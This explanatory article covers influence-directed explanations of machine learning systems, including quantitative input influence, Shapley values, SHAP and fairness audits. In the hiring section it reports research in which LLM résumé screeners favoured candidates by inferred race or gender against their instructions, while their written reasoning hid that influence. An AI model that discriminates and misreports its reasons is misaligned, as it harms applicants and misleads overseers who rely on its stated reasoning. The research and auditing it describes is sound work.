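# Influence-directed explanations of machine learning systems

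## What an influence-directed explanation is

An influence-directed explanation accounts for a machine learning system's behaviour by identifying the factors that drove it and what those factors mean. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen, Matt Fredrikson, Klas Leino and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the approach between 2016 and 2018, first for systems that make decisions about people and then for neural networks that classify images.

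Suppose a bank uses machine learning to decide on loans. Its system uses a *model*, a function that a training procedure has fitted to records of past cases. The model takes *inputs* about an applicant, such as income, debts and postcode, and returns a *score*, a number that the bank compares with a threshold. An applicant whose score falls below the threshold will want to know what information about her the model used. A regulator may want to know the same about all the applicants together.

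This is hard to answer, even with the formula. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Vienna a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The company that produced the score told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that explanation insufficient. This was reasonable, because equal weights do not mean equal effects. If an address can add 0 to 10 points to a score and age only 0 to 1, the address can move the score ten times as far, even though the formula weights both the same. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation either, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the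 company used and how.

Sen's doctoral dissertation, *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018), divides the problem into identifying which factors influenced the outcome (influence) and working out what those factors mean (interpretation). A *factor* can be an input, an intermediate result that the model computes on the way to its score, or a unit inside a neural network. The *influence* of a factor is how much some chosen aspect of the system's behaviour changes when one changes that factor and holds the other factors at the same level fixed.

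A debt-to-income ratio needs little interpretation, since people chose the input and know what it measures. Pixels are harder to interpret. In Fortune's *Did Artificial Intelligence Deny You Credit?* (2017), an article for general readers, Datta gives the example of a system that detects tumours in scans, where people would want a list of tumour characteristics because a list of influential pixels would be of little use. Conversely, somebody might establish that part of a network responds to tumour edges and still not know whether the diagnosis depended on it.

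### Association and intervention

Two quantities have an *association* when they vary together in the records, for whatever reason. An *intervention* sets a factor to a value it would not otherwise have had, to see what changes. The Carnegie Mellon group base their notion of influence on intervention, and another of Datta's examples shows why association is not enough.

Suppose a credit model has two inputs, the applicant's race and her debt-to-income ratio, and it has approved only white applicants. Every white applicant in the bank's file has a ratio below 40%, and every other applicant has a ratio above it. Two different programs could have produced this file, one that approves anyone whose ratio is below 40% and one that approves anyone who is white. The programs agree on every case in the file, so an auditor can't tell them apart using any statistic computed from it, even if the bank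 adds more cases of the same kind.

Altered applications can. Take a refused applicant who is not white and whose ratio is 55%, and submit her application again with one entry changed:

| Application | Program that uses the ratio | Program that uses race |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | refuse | refuse |
| Race changed to white, ratio still 55% | refuse | approve |
| Ratio changed to 30%, race as before | approve | refuse |

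The test can mislead because nobody in the file is white with a ratio of 55%. The altered application is therefore unlike anything in the model's training data, and a complicated model may behave oddly on it. The auditor has also changed only an entry on a form, so the result shows how the model uses the race entry. It does not show what this applicant's debts would have been if she had grown up white, and an explanation of the model does not need to settle that.

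The difference between influence and correlation can matter legally. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, imagine a moving company whose hiring system receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two inputs are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. If the system decides on lifting ability, the company may be able to plead business necessity against a charge of discrimination, but its records would show much the same correlations if the system decided on gender. The European court came close to the same idea. Its press release suggests that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This would describe the outcome of an intervention, though the Court offers it as only one suitable form of explanation.

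### Converged use and indirect use

Changing one input at a time works well on a model with two inputs, but Sen names two difficulties with doing this on realistic systems.

*Converged use* is Datta's term for the fact that machine learning systems typically combine a large number of inputs. His article describes a lender that grants credit to applicants who meet two of three criteria: a credit score above 600, ownership of a car, and a fully repaid home loan. If an applicant meets none of them, changing any one would still leave her refused. Tested singly, each input has no influence on the refusal, even though the decision depends only on these three inputs. A usable measure of influence therefore has to allow for changing several inputs together, and it needs some principle for dividing their joint effect among them.

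*Indirect use* is a different problem, in which a system infers information that nobody gave it and then uses it. In 2012, the department store Target drew criticism for predicting from customers' shopping histories which of them were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. Target drew this inference on purpose, but *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) points out that the privacy concern persists even if nobody draws it explicitly. A model trained only to sell baby products may come to rely on much the same combination of purchases, without any variable called "pregnancy".

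An auditor cannot use the test with the altered application here because the form has no pregnancy entry to alter. She can change individual purchases, but she wants to change the quantity that the model computes from them. Deleting the protected information from the inputs would not help either, because the inputs never included it.

More recent cases come from large language models that screen job applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly comparable standing and paired them by city. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, even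 though the prompts told them not to discriminate. Across this experiment and a companion one on highly selective hiring, the gaps in interview rates were as high as 7.6%. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar effect for gender in five models tested in a Japanese corporate setting. The models inferred gender from candidates' names and scored women higher, even when explicitly instructed to disregard name and gender.

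A model's stated reasons are poor evidence of what influenced its decision, at least for tasks like résumé screening, where a plausible justification is easy to produce after the fact. In conditions where the decisions showed a clear bias, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with a second model as reviewer, and found none. They then took 63 résumés on which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had reversed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning contained no acknowledgment of that signal either.

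### Inside a neural network

Finding a quantity that the model computes for itself requires looking inside the model. A neural network is made of *neurons*, or units, each of which computes a weighted sum of several numbers and passes on the result, often after setting negative values to zero. Neurons are arranged in *layers*. In the simplest networks, the first layer takes the inputs, each later layer takes its numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer produces the score. A neuron's *activation* is the number it outputs for a particular case.

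A toy loan network with two neurons, A and B, is enough to see how these fit together. Income and debt are in units of $10,000:

A = max(0, income − debt)

B = max(0, income + debt − 2)

score = 3A + 0.1B

For an applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 3, A's activation is 2, B's is 6, and the score is 6.6.

The *gradient* of the score with respect to a quantity is the change in the score per small change in that quantity, with the others at the same level held fixed. The gradient is 3 for A and 0.1 for B. B is three times as active as A, but a small increase in A raises the score thirty times as much as the same increase in B. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) similarly point out in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* that a unit in a real image network may be highly active on an image without necessarily contributing to the prediction. Gradients with respect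 to the inputs work the same way. Income feeds both neurons, so its gradient is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1, and an extra $1,000 of income (0.1 units) raises the score by 0.31.

Gradients are local, meaning they measure the effect of small changes around a particular input. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 3 and debts of 5. Because her debts exceed her income, A is zero and stays there if her income rises slightly. The gradient for income is only 0.1, which makes income look almost irrelevant to her score of 0.6. Yet if her income rose to 8, her score would rise to 10.1. How influential income is therefore depends on which applicants are considered and how large the changes are.

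In the toy network, A clearly represents the money left over after debts. A real network may have many thousands of neurons with weights learned in training, and nobody has written down what any neuron is for, so interpreting them requires evidence.

The college experiment provides an example of such evidence. A college name may signal prestige or region as well as race, as Karvonen and Marks concede, so the gap in interview rates alone does not show what the models were responding to. They therefore looked for race inside the open-source models they tested. Using a separate synthetic dataset, they averaged the activations in each layer over texts that signalled a Black person and over texts that signalled a white person, then took the difference and scaled it. The result was a *direction*, a fixed weighted combination of the activations in a layer. As a model processed the résumés, they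 shifted its activations along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for gender. The college gap mostly disappeared, typically falling below 2.5%.

This experiment resembles an influence-directed explanation, though Karvonen and Marks do not present it as one. Resetting the directions changed the decisions, which is evidence of influence, and the texts used to derive the race direction are the grounds for interpreting it as race. Karvonen and Marks call this their strongest evidence that the models inferred race from the college, but they allow that race may not be the full explanation. Because they reset the directions in every layer at once, the result does not show where in the network the inference happens.

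### Where the approach comes from

The Carnegie Mellon work first studied the influence of a system's inputs, then that of its internal parts. In 2016 Datta and colleagues introduced quantitative input influence, a family of measures for inputs that an analyst can compute by querying the system, without examining its internals. In 2017 Datta and colleagues analyzed the program itself and defined proxy use, in which an intermediate result is strongly associated with protected information and also affects the decision. In 2018 Leino and colleagues measured the influence of neurons inside image networks, and Sen's dissertation applied the same two questions to both indirect use and image networks. From 2020 members of the group applied the method to language models, first to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and then to BERT, a widely used model for processing text. Researchers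 now use related methods to trace computations in large language models.

Influence-directed explanations are different from *influence functions*, despite the similar name. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted influence functions from robust statistics to estimate how a model's predictions would change if a particular training example had been absent or slightly different. Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data, whereas the influence that Datta, Sen and their colleagues measure concerns how a trained model uses its input.

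## The influence of a single input

Resubmitting an application with one entry changed shows how that entry affects the model's output for that applicant. Datta and colleagues developed this test into a numerical measure called *quantitative input influence*. An analyst can compute it for one person, a group or a whole population if she can query the system and has the data it runs on.

She begins by choosing a *quantity of interest*, the number that states which behaviour she wants to explain, such as the share of women whom a company's system hires. She computes it on the real records. Then she replaces one input in every record with a random value, leaves the other inputs as they were, and computes the quantity again. The influence of the input is the first result minus the second:

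influence of input i = Q(X) − Q(X with input i redrawn)

X is a case from the population and Q is the quantity of interest. The replacement value comes from a second case drawn independently of the first, so in practice the analyst can copy it from a randomly chosen record in the file. Redrawing everyone's gender this way keeps the proportions of men and women about the same, but a person's redrawn gender has no connection with their other entries.

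Statisticians already used a similar operation called *permutation importance*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. It shuffles one input across the records and measures how much accuracy a model loses. Datta and colleagues instead measure how much the model's behaviour changes, so they don't need to know which decisions were correct.

### The moving company

In the moving company example, where applicants' gender and lifting ability are correlated, the system hires 20% of the women. When the analyst replaces each woman's gender with a randomly drawn value, the share stays at 20%, so gender has an influence of 0. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, the share goes up by 20%, and Datta and colleagues conclude that lifting ability has more influence.

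The example doesn't include the rest of the numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that men and women apply in equal numbers, that 60% of the men and 20% of the women can lift heavy weights, and that the system hires exactly those who can. Across all applicants, 40% can lift heavy weights, so a woman whose lifting ability was redrawn at random from all applicants would have a 40% chance of being hired. The influence of lifting ability on the women's hiring rate is therefore 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. It is negative because the women's real lifting abilities make their hiring rate lower than randomly drawn ones would.

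The result depends heavily on the quantity of interest, even though the system stays the same:

| Quantity of interest | Real data | Lifting ability redrawn | Influence of lifting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one woman who cannot lift gets the job | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Share of women hired | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Gap between the men's rate and the women's | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Share of all applicants hired | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
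| Chance that an applicant's decision stays the same | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Gender has an influence of 0 in every row. An applicant who wants to know why she failed needs the first row, while a regulator concerned about discrimination would look at the gap, which here is entirely due to lifting ability. American employment guidelines divide one group's hiring rate by the other's, with 80% as the usual threshold. Datta and colleagues subtract the rates instead, because the ratio becomes unstable when a system approves few people.

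The share of all applicants hired can hide an input's influence. Redrawing lifting ability makes some applicants lose the job and equally many others gain it, so the share stays the same even though the system uses only lifting ability. An applicant who can lift loses the job with probability 0.6, and one who cannot gains it with probability 0.4. Counting changes in both directions, the decision changes with probability 0.48 across all applicants. Datta and colleagues use this probability, the chance that redrawing an input changes the decision, as their general measure of the input's importance.

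The replacement can also be a fixed value. For example, to explain why applicant A failed and applicant B succeeded, the analyst can copy B's entries into A's application and see which of them change the outcome.

### Removing gender from the inputs

Datta and colleagues tried the measure on two datasets. *Adult* consists of US census records, and models trained on it predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Arrests* comes from a US survey of people born between 1980 and 1984. Models trained on it use age, gender, race, region, drug use and smoking to predict whether someone has a history of arrests. These models stand in for a predictive policing system.

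They trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset, once with gender among the inputs and once without. For each classifier, they computed the influence of gender with the general measure above, along with several measures of association between gender and the decisions. One of these was *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another and is 0 when the two are unrelated.

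| Dataset and classifier | Mutual information, with gender | Mutual information, without | Influence, with gender | Influence, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Adult, decision tree | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Adult, ensemble of trees | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0 |
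| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Arrests, decision tree | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Arrests, ensemble of trees | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0 |

An influence of 0.036 means that redrawing gender at random changed 3.6% of the decisions. The highest possible influence is well below 1, because a random draw often returns the same gender. About two-thirds of the people in the adult dataset are men, so gender would have an influence of only about 0.44 even in a model that decided on gender alone.

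The zeros were expected, since a model without a gender input cannot respond to a change in it. The mutual information changed little, and even rose in two of the arrests models, because the other inputs still carried information about gender. An auditor who relied on the mutual information could not have told the models that used the gender entry from those that never received it. The disparity between men and women changed more than the mutual information in some models, but it increased in some and decreased in others.

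A zero clears only the gender entry, since it does not rule out indirect use.

In a harder test of the measure, Datta and colleagues built discrimination into the data themselves. They gave people random postcodes, marked a fraction of the postcodes as discriminatory, and assigned a negative outcome to every member of the protected group in those postcodes. As they increased the fraction, the influence of gender in the adult dataset rose almost in proportion, while the influence of marital status, originally the highest, fell.

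Estimating an input's influence takes little computation. With 37,000 sampled cases, an estimate has less than a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01, however large the dataset. The computation took about a second for most of the classifiers, but more than five minutes for the support vector machine, which is slow to query.

Publishing the results could reveal information about the people in the data, so Datta and colleagues also calculated how much random noise would hide any one person's contribution. The noise is negligible for large groups, but it can matter when measuring the gap between a small group and everyone else. For the 271 people whose race is recorded as "other" in the adult dataset, the noise would exceed 0.005 about 13% of the time, which is above the paper's limit for a useful figure.

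### Influence on the gap

The same experiments measured which inputs widen or narrow the gap between groups. By the formula, an input has a positive influence on the gap if redrawing it makes the gap smaller. Datta and colleagues mistakenly call such an influence negative when they discuss their results, so the figures below follow the formula.

In the adult dataset, marital status had an influence of 0.09 on the gap between men and women, somewhat more than the 0.07 for sex itself. The relationship input, which records whether someone is a husband, a wife, a child and so on, had an influence of −0.09, so redrawing it widened the gap. The other ten inputs had little effect.

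In the arrests data, where the gap was between racial groups, drug history had an influence of −0.08 and smoking −0.05, while race itself had an influence of only 0.01. Drug history reduced the gap in this model, although its correlation with race might suggest that it would add to it. An auditor could not have learned this from the correlation alone. Datta and colleagues write that redrawing most inputs in arrests widened the gap, but their plotted figures show this for only two of the six inputs, drug history and smoking.

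They also infer from the adult results that a classifier without the gap-widening inputs would be fairer, but this does not follow. Redrawing marital status shows how an existing model responds, but a new model trained without it might recover much the same information from relationship or age.

### Unrealistic cases

Marital status and relationship also illustrate the main objection to independent draws. If the analyst redraws marital status alone, some records will describe a husband who has never married. As with the altered loan application, the model may behave oddly on such cases, but its output for them still counts towards the average. The large, opposite figures for these two inputs may be partly due to this, though Datta and colleagues did not check. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), which uses independent draws by default, acknowledges that they can force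 a model to extrapolate when inputs are correlated.

The obvious remedy is to draw the replacement conditionally, from cases whose other inputs match. A husband would then receive only a marital status that husbands have. This measure differs from quantitative input influence, which draws the replacement independently of the case. Datta and colleagues' general definition lets the analyst choose another distribution for the replacement, but the draw is still independent.

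The remedy has a drawback, which appears in a model with two inputs, x1 and x2. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. The model outputs x1 and ignores x2. Influence is again the probability that redrawing an input changes the output.

When both inputs are 1, an independent draw for x1 gives 0 half the time, which changes the output, while a draw for x2 never affects it. If x1 is instead drawn conditionally, from the cases in which x2 is 1, its value never changes, because x1 is also 1 in all of those cases. The same reasoning applies when both inputs are 0.

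| Replacement | Influence of x1 | Influence of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draw | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional draw | 0 | 0 |

Conditional draws can't distinguish the input that fully determines the output from the one that the model ignores. Independent draws can, but only by creating cases that never occur, in which x1 and x2 differ.

An older measure has the same problem. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), Datta, Datta and colleagues counted how often changing an input changes the outcome, but only where the altered case is also in the dataset. They noted that real data may well not include the altered case. In the tiny model it is always missing, so their measure would give 0 for both inputs.

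Conditional draws show whether an input adds anything that the other inputs do not already contain, which is useful to know. In the tiny model, x1 adds nothing, but using that result to decide which input the model uses would give the wrong answer.

### The dispute over conditional draws

Most of the published debate concerns a related procedure, in which the analyst keeps some of a person's inputs and averages the model's output over possible values of the rest. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a popular explanation method, in 2017. It applies this procedure to many combinations of inputs and summarises the results as Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among its contributors. The analyst can again use independent or conditional draws for the missing inputs.

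Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, tested both independent and conditional draws on the same copied-input model. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to explain. With independent draws, x1 gets all of it. With conditional draws, keeping x2 at 1 already implies that x1 is 1, so x2 gets credit too, and each input receives 0.25. Averaging over the missing inputs conditionally therefore makes the unused input look used, which is the reverse of the earlier error, where redrawing one input conditionally made the used input look unused.

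Janzing and colleagues argue for independent draws by distinguishing a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. Real attributes may affect one another, but the model's output depends only on the numbers. Setting one number by hand leaves the others unchanged, so there is no reason to adjust their distribution. Janzing and colleagues credit the 2016 work on input influence with the same ideas, at least implicitly. They also note that SHAP was defined with conditional draws, while its software used independent ones as an easier approximation. They consider the approximation correct and attempts to "improve" it mistaken.

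This argument seems correct if the question is how the model works. Their experiments add less support, because they used linear models and defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its difference from the average. Independent draws came closer to this figure than conditional ones did, but in theory independent draws give exactly that product for a linear model, so the definition largely decided the result in advance.

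Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional draws depends on the purpose. Their first example is a model that predicts which borrowers will default. They used each kind of draw to rank every applicant's inputs by importance, then set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one at a time and tracked the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much further when the ranking came from independent draws. They explain that conditional draws spread credit to correlated inputs that the model may not use, and changing an input the model doesn't use does not help the applicant.

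Conditional draws work better in their second example. They took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had left out. The researcher here is interested in the biology and would be willing to use a different model. Chen and colleagues got similar results from independent draws by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, while estimating the conditional distributions took six hours.

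In a third test, closer to an audit, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but it still received credit under conditional draws because it is correlated with inputs the model used. They suggest that this could help detect reliance on a deliberately excluded sensitive attribute. Such credit could raise a suspicion, but they concede that an ordinary correlation could too, and neither shows that the model computes anything resembling the excluded attribute.

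A third way of filling in the missing inputs includes indirect effects, where changing one input changes another. For instance, more education might raise an applicant's income, which might in turn raise her score. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that independent draws leave these effects out. Including them requires assuming a causal graph of how the inputs affect one another in the world. This method would suit an applicant deciding what to change about her life better than an auditor asking which inputs the model uses.

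Independent draws are still the most common choice, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most widely used software relies on them. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) instead fills in missing inputs from the most similar training cases to avoid implausible combinations. However, *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that errors in the estimated conditional distribution carry over into the explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that independent and conditional draws agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, and they ask researchers to report which kind they used.

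Conditional draws also do not make it easier to rank inputs that nearly duplicate each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It extends this result to conditional draws where two inputs have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice matters to the people who read the explanations. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight versions of the Shapley value, and collected 3,735 case reviews. Participants found the explanations clearest when each missing input was drawn independently. Conditional draws made them more confident in their decisions, but no version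 reliably made those decisions more accurate, so the added confidence was unwarranted.

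## The joint influence of several inputs

When a system combines its inputs, as the lender with three criteria does, redrawing one input at a time can find no influence. Datta and colleagues give a simpler example, a model that approves only people who are old and have a high income. For a young applicant with a low income, age and income each have an influence of 0, because changing only one of them would not get her approved.

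The same thing happens with real data. Datta and colleagues computed the influence of each input on the outcomes of 19,537 people in the adult dataset. For more than half of them, every input had an influence of 0.

### Redrawing inputs together

The obvious remedy is to redraw several inputs at once. For a set of inputs S, the *set influence* is:

influence of S = Q(X) − Q(X with every input in S redrawn)

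The analyst copies the new values for the whole set from one randomly chosen record. The redrawn inputs therefore keep their usual dependence on one another and lose only their connection with the inputs outside the set. For example, redrawing marital status and relationship together would not create a record of a husband who has never married.

The *marginal influence* of an input is what it adds when the analyst is already redrawing other inputs:

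marginal influence of i given S = influence of S and i together − influence of S

Suppose that half of all people are old, half have a high income, and the two are independent. Let the quantity of interest be the chance that the young applicant keeps her actual outcome, a refusal. Redrawing both inputs makes her old with a high income a quarter of the time, so the pair has an influence of 1/4. (If the quantity were her chance of approval, the influence would be −1/4.)

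How much of the 1/4 belongs to age depends on the order. If the analyst redraws age and then income, age adds 0 and income adds 1/4, while the reverse order gives age all the credit. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing revenue among partners, averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of the marginal influence of i given the inputs before it

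For the young applicant, each input gets (0 + 1/4)/2 = 1/8. The same calculation for two other applicants gives different results:

| Applicant | Outcome | Age alone | Income alone | Both | Shapley value of age | Shapley value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | refused | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Old, low income | refused | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 3/8 |
| Old, high income | approved | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

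Age has a negative value for the old applicant with a low income because it counted in her favour. Redrawing her income alone would get her approved half the time, but redrawing her age as well would lower the chance to a quarter.

### The axioms as claims about information use

Datta and colleagues defend the Shapley value as the only measure that satisfies certain axioms. These axioms come from the theory of dividing money. A decision is not a sum of money, so each axiom needs a separate justification as a claim about how a model uses information.

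*Symmetry* requires two inputs to have equal influence if redrawing either one makes the same difference, whatever else the analyst redraws. This is easy to accept if the explanation concerns only the model, but someone who also cares how the inputs affect one another in the world might reject it. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) relaxes symmetry for this reason. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this lets the analyst average over only orders that place causes before their effects.

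*Efficiency* requires the values to add up to the joint influence of all the inputs, which here is the chance that redrawing the person's whole record would change her outcome. (A similar requirement for explanations of neural networks is called completeness.) Datta and colleagues find this total natural because changing a person's inputs will rarely matter if almost everybody gets the same outcome. That justifies the total, but not the requirement that individual influences add up to it, which is best seen as a convention for presenting influence as shares. For the old applicant with a high income, each input alone has an influence of 1/2, and these figures are correct even though they sum to more than the joint influence of 3/4.

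*Monotonicity* requires gender to have at least as high a value for one loan application as for another if redrawing gender makes at least as much difference to the first, whatever else the analyst redraws. This is the hardest of the three properties to dispute. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity together.

Shapley's original proof used *additivity* instead of monotonicity. Additivity requires that if one quantity of interest is the sum of two others, an input's influence on it is the sum of its influences on those two. Datta and colleagues find this difficult to justify because multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant would then multiply every influence by the same constant. This objection seems weak, since multiplying by a constant only changes the units, and their own formula for influence behaves the same way.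 The Shapley value also satisfies additivity whichever axioms one derives it from, so using Young's proof does not avoid the property.

Earlier work by Datta and colleagues on influence in classification gives a better reason for caution. They also required that influence not depend on how an input's values are labelled, so swapping the codes for "male" and "female" should change nothing. They proved that this requirement, additivity and a rule that unused inputs get 0 together force every influence to be 0. If a function returns 1 for exactly one combination of inputs, gender must have the same influence whether that combination is male or female. The sum of the male and female versions ignores gender, so by additivity the two equal influences add to 0, and each must be 0. Every model is a weighted sum of such functions, so its influences must be 0 too. The Shapley value avoids this result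 because it treats a person's real values differently from redrawn ones.

### The Banzhaf index

The *Banzhaf index*, another measure from the study of voting power, averages an input's marginal influence over all sets of the other inputs, giving each set equal weight. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to each *size* of set. The two measures agree when there are two inputs but can differ when there are more.

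Suppose an applicant meets none of the three criteria, of which the lender requires two. The criteria are independent, and half of all people meet each one. Redrawing one input has an influence of 0, redrawing two has 1/4, and redrawing all three has 1/2. Each input then has a Shapley value of 1/6 and a Banzhaf index of 3/16. The Banzhaf indices add up to 9/16, more than the joint influence of 1/2, so the Banzhaf index is not efficient.

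The Banzhaf index has a different advantage. If the analyst merges two inputs into one, the merged input's index equals the sum of the separate indices. Merging two of the lender's criteria leaves their combined Banzhaf index at 3/8 but raises their combined Shapley value from 1/3 to 3/8. This could matter in the adult dataset, which records education twice, as a category and as a number.

Datta and colleagues suggest using the Banzhaf index when large sets of inputs are likely to have a significant influence, and the Shapley value when small sets might. For the adult dataset, which has 13 inputs, the effect of redrawing one input alone has a weight of 1/13 in that input's Shapley value but only 1/4,096 in its Banzhaf index.

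### Estimating the values and reporting them

Thirteen inputs can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so the analyst estimates the Shapley value by sampling. She picks a random order and a random record. In the person's file, she replaces every input that comes before the measured one in that order with the record's value, and notes the decision. She then replaces the measured input too and notes the decision again. The estimate is the average difference between the two decisions over many repetitions.

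Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error. If each of k samples lies within a range of width w, then:

chance of an error of at least ε ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²/w²)

Datta and colleagues claim that 37,000 samples keep the error below 0.01 with at least 95% probability. This holds for set influence, where each sample is 0 or 1. For Shapley values, a sampled marginal influence can also be −1, which doubles the range of possible values. At the same probability, 37,000 samples then guarantee only an error below about 0.014, and an error below 0.01 would take about 74,000. Computing one person's Shapley values took 7 to 9 seconds for most classifiers and 42 minutes for the support vector machine.

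Datta and colleagues used these estimates to write reports for people whose outcomes might surprise them. One of these people, "Mr. X", is a 23-year-old craft worker who has never married and whose schooling ended at 11th grade. He has capital gains of $14,344, yet the model classified him as having a low income. Only 2.1% of people in the data with capital gains above $10,000 have low incomes, so he might suspect that the model classified him this way because of his ethnicity or his country, Vietnam. According to his report, marital status, relationship and education contributed most to the classification.

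The quantity of interest in these reports is the chance of a positive classification, so a negative value means an input counted towards "low income". Mr. X's values must add up to the negative of the share of people the model classifies as high-income, so positive values, mainly for his capital gains, partly offset the large negative ones.

"Mr. Z", from the arrests dataset, had no history of drug use or smoking, but the model still predicted a history of arrests. The most influential inputs were his race, birth year and gender. Because the draws are independent, correlation alone could not have produced this result. The result is useful evidence about the model, but Datta and colleagues did not test whether people like Mr. X and Mr. Z would understand their reports.

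### The relation to SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write a model's output for one person as its average output plus a share for each input:

output = average output + share of input 1 + … + share of input n

The shares in SHAP are Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee list quantitative input influence among three earlier methods that used them, and describe its sampling procedure as nearly identical to one of the other two. SHAP starts with every input missing and fills in the person's real values, while Datta and colleagues start with the person's real values and replace them with random draws. If both methods draw the missing inputs independently of the ones they keep, averaging over all orders of the inputs gives the same shares.

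SHAP added a common framework for six existing methods and a faster way to estimate the shares. This method, Kernel SHAP, estimates them all with a single weighted regression. SHAP explains one output at a time, while quantitative input influence can also explain a gap between groups.

Lundberg and Lee claim that three properties determine the shares uniquely. The shares must add up to the output, missing inputs must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if its contribution rises or stays the same. They consider symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, disprove this with a model that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1 in the case being explained and almost always 0 otherwise. Adding the inputs in one fixed order satisfies all three properties but gives nearly all the credit to the last input, whereas the Shapley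 value gives each input about a third.

### Many Shapley values for one model

Sundararajan and Najmi mainly object that even a correct uniqueness proof settles little, because it applies only after the analyst has decided what the output is when some inputs are missing, and different decisions give different Shapley values. In a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, Shapley values computed by drawing the missing inputs conditional on the known ones credited all seven.

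Sundararajan and Najmi propose filling in missing inputs from a single *baseline* case and prove that the resulting method is the only one that satisfies a longer list of axioms. But the analyst still has to choose the baseline. If the young applicant is compared with an old person on a high income, age and income get equal credit for the refusal. If the applicant is compared with a young person on a high income, age and income both get 0, because the model refuses that person too. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful, since a baseline that matches the applicant's age would give credit only to things the applicant can change.

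They also describe quantitative input influence as drawing every missing input separately, and Kumar and colleagues do the same. This is a mistake, because the 2016 definition copies all the missing inputs from one record. The two methods can give substantially different results. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. When both are 1, the total credit is 0.5 if the analyst draws them together and 0.75 if she draws them separately.

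The objection is right about uniqueness, but it weakens quantitative input influence less than it would a method that claims to give the one correct answer, because Datta and colleagues explicitly let the analyst choose the quantity of interest, the replacement distribution and the way of averaging. Yair Zick, one of those colleagues, later went further in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2019), which states that no single set of axioms is universally correct. The paper derives a family of measures that uses only existing records and their labels, partly to avoid testing a medical classifier on unrealistic inputs such as pregnant men.

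*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents the Shapley value as the only attribution method with four desirable properties. Sarpong and Commey stress that this uniqueness result does not settle how to treat missing inputs.

### Questions that Shapley values do not answer

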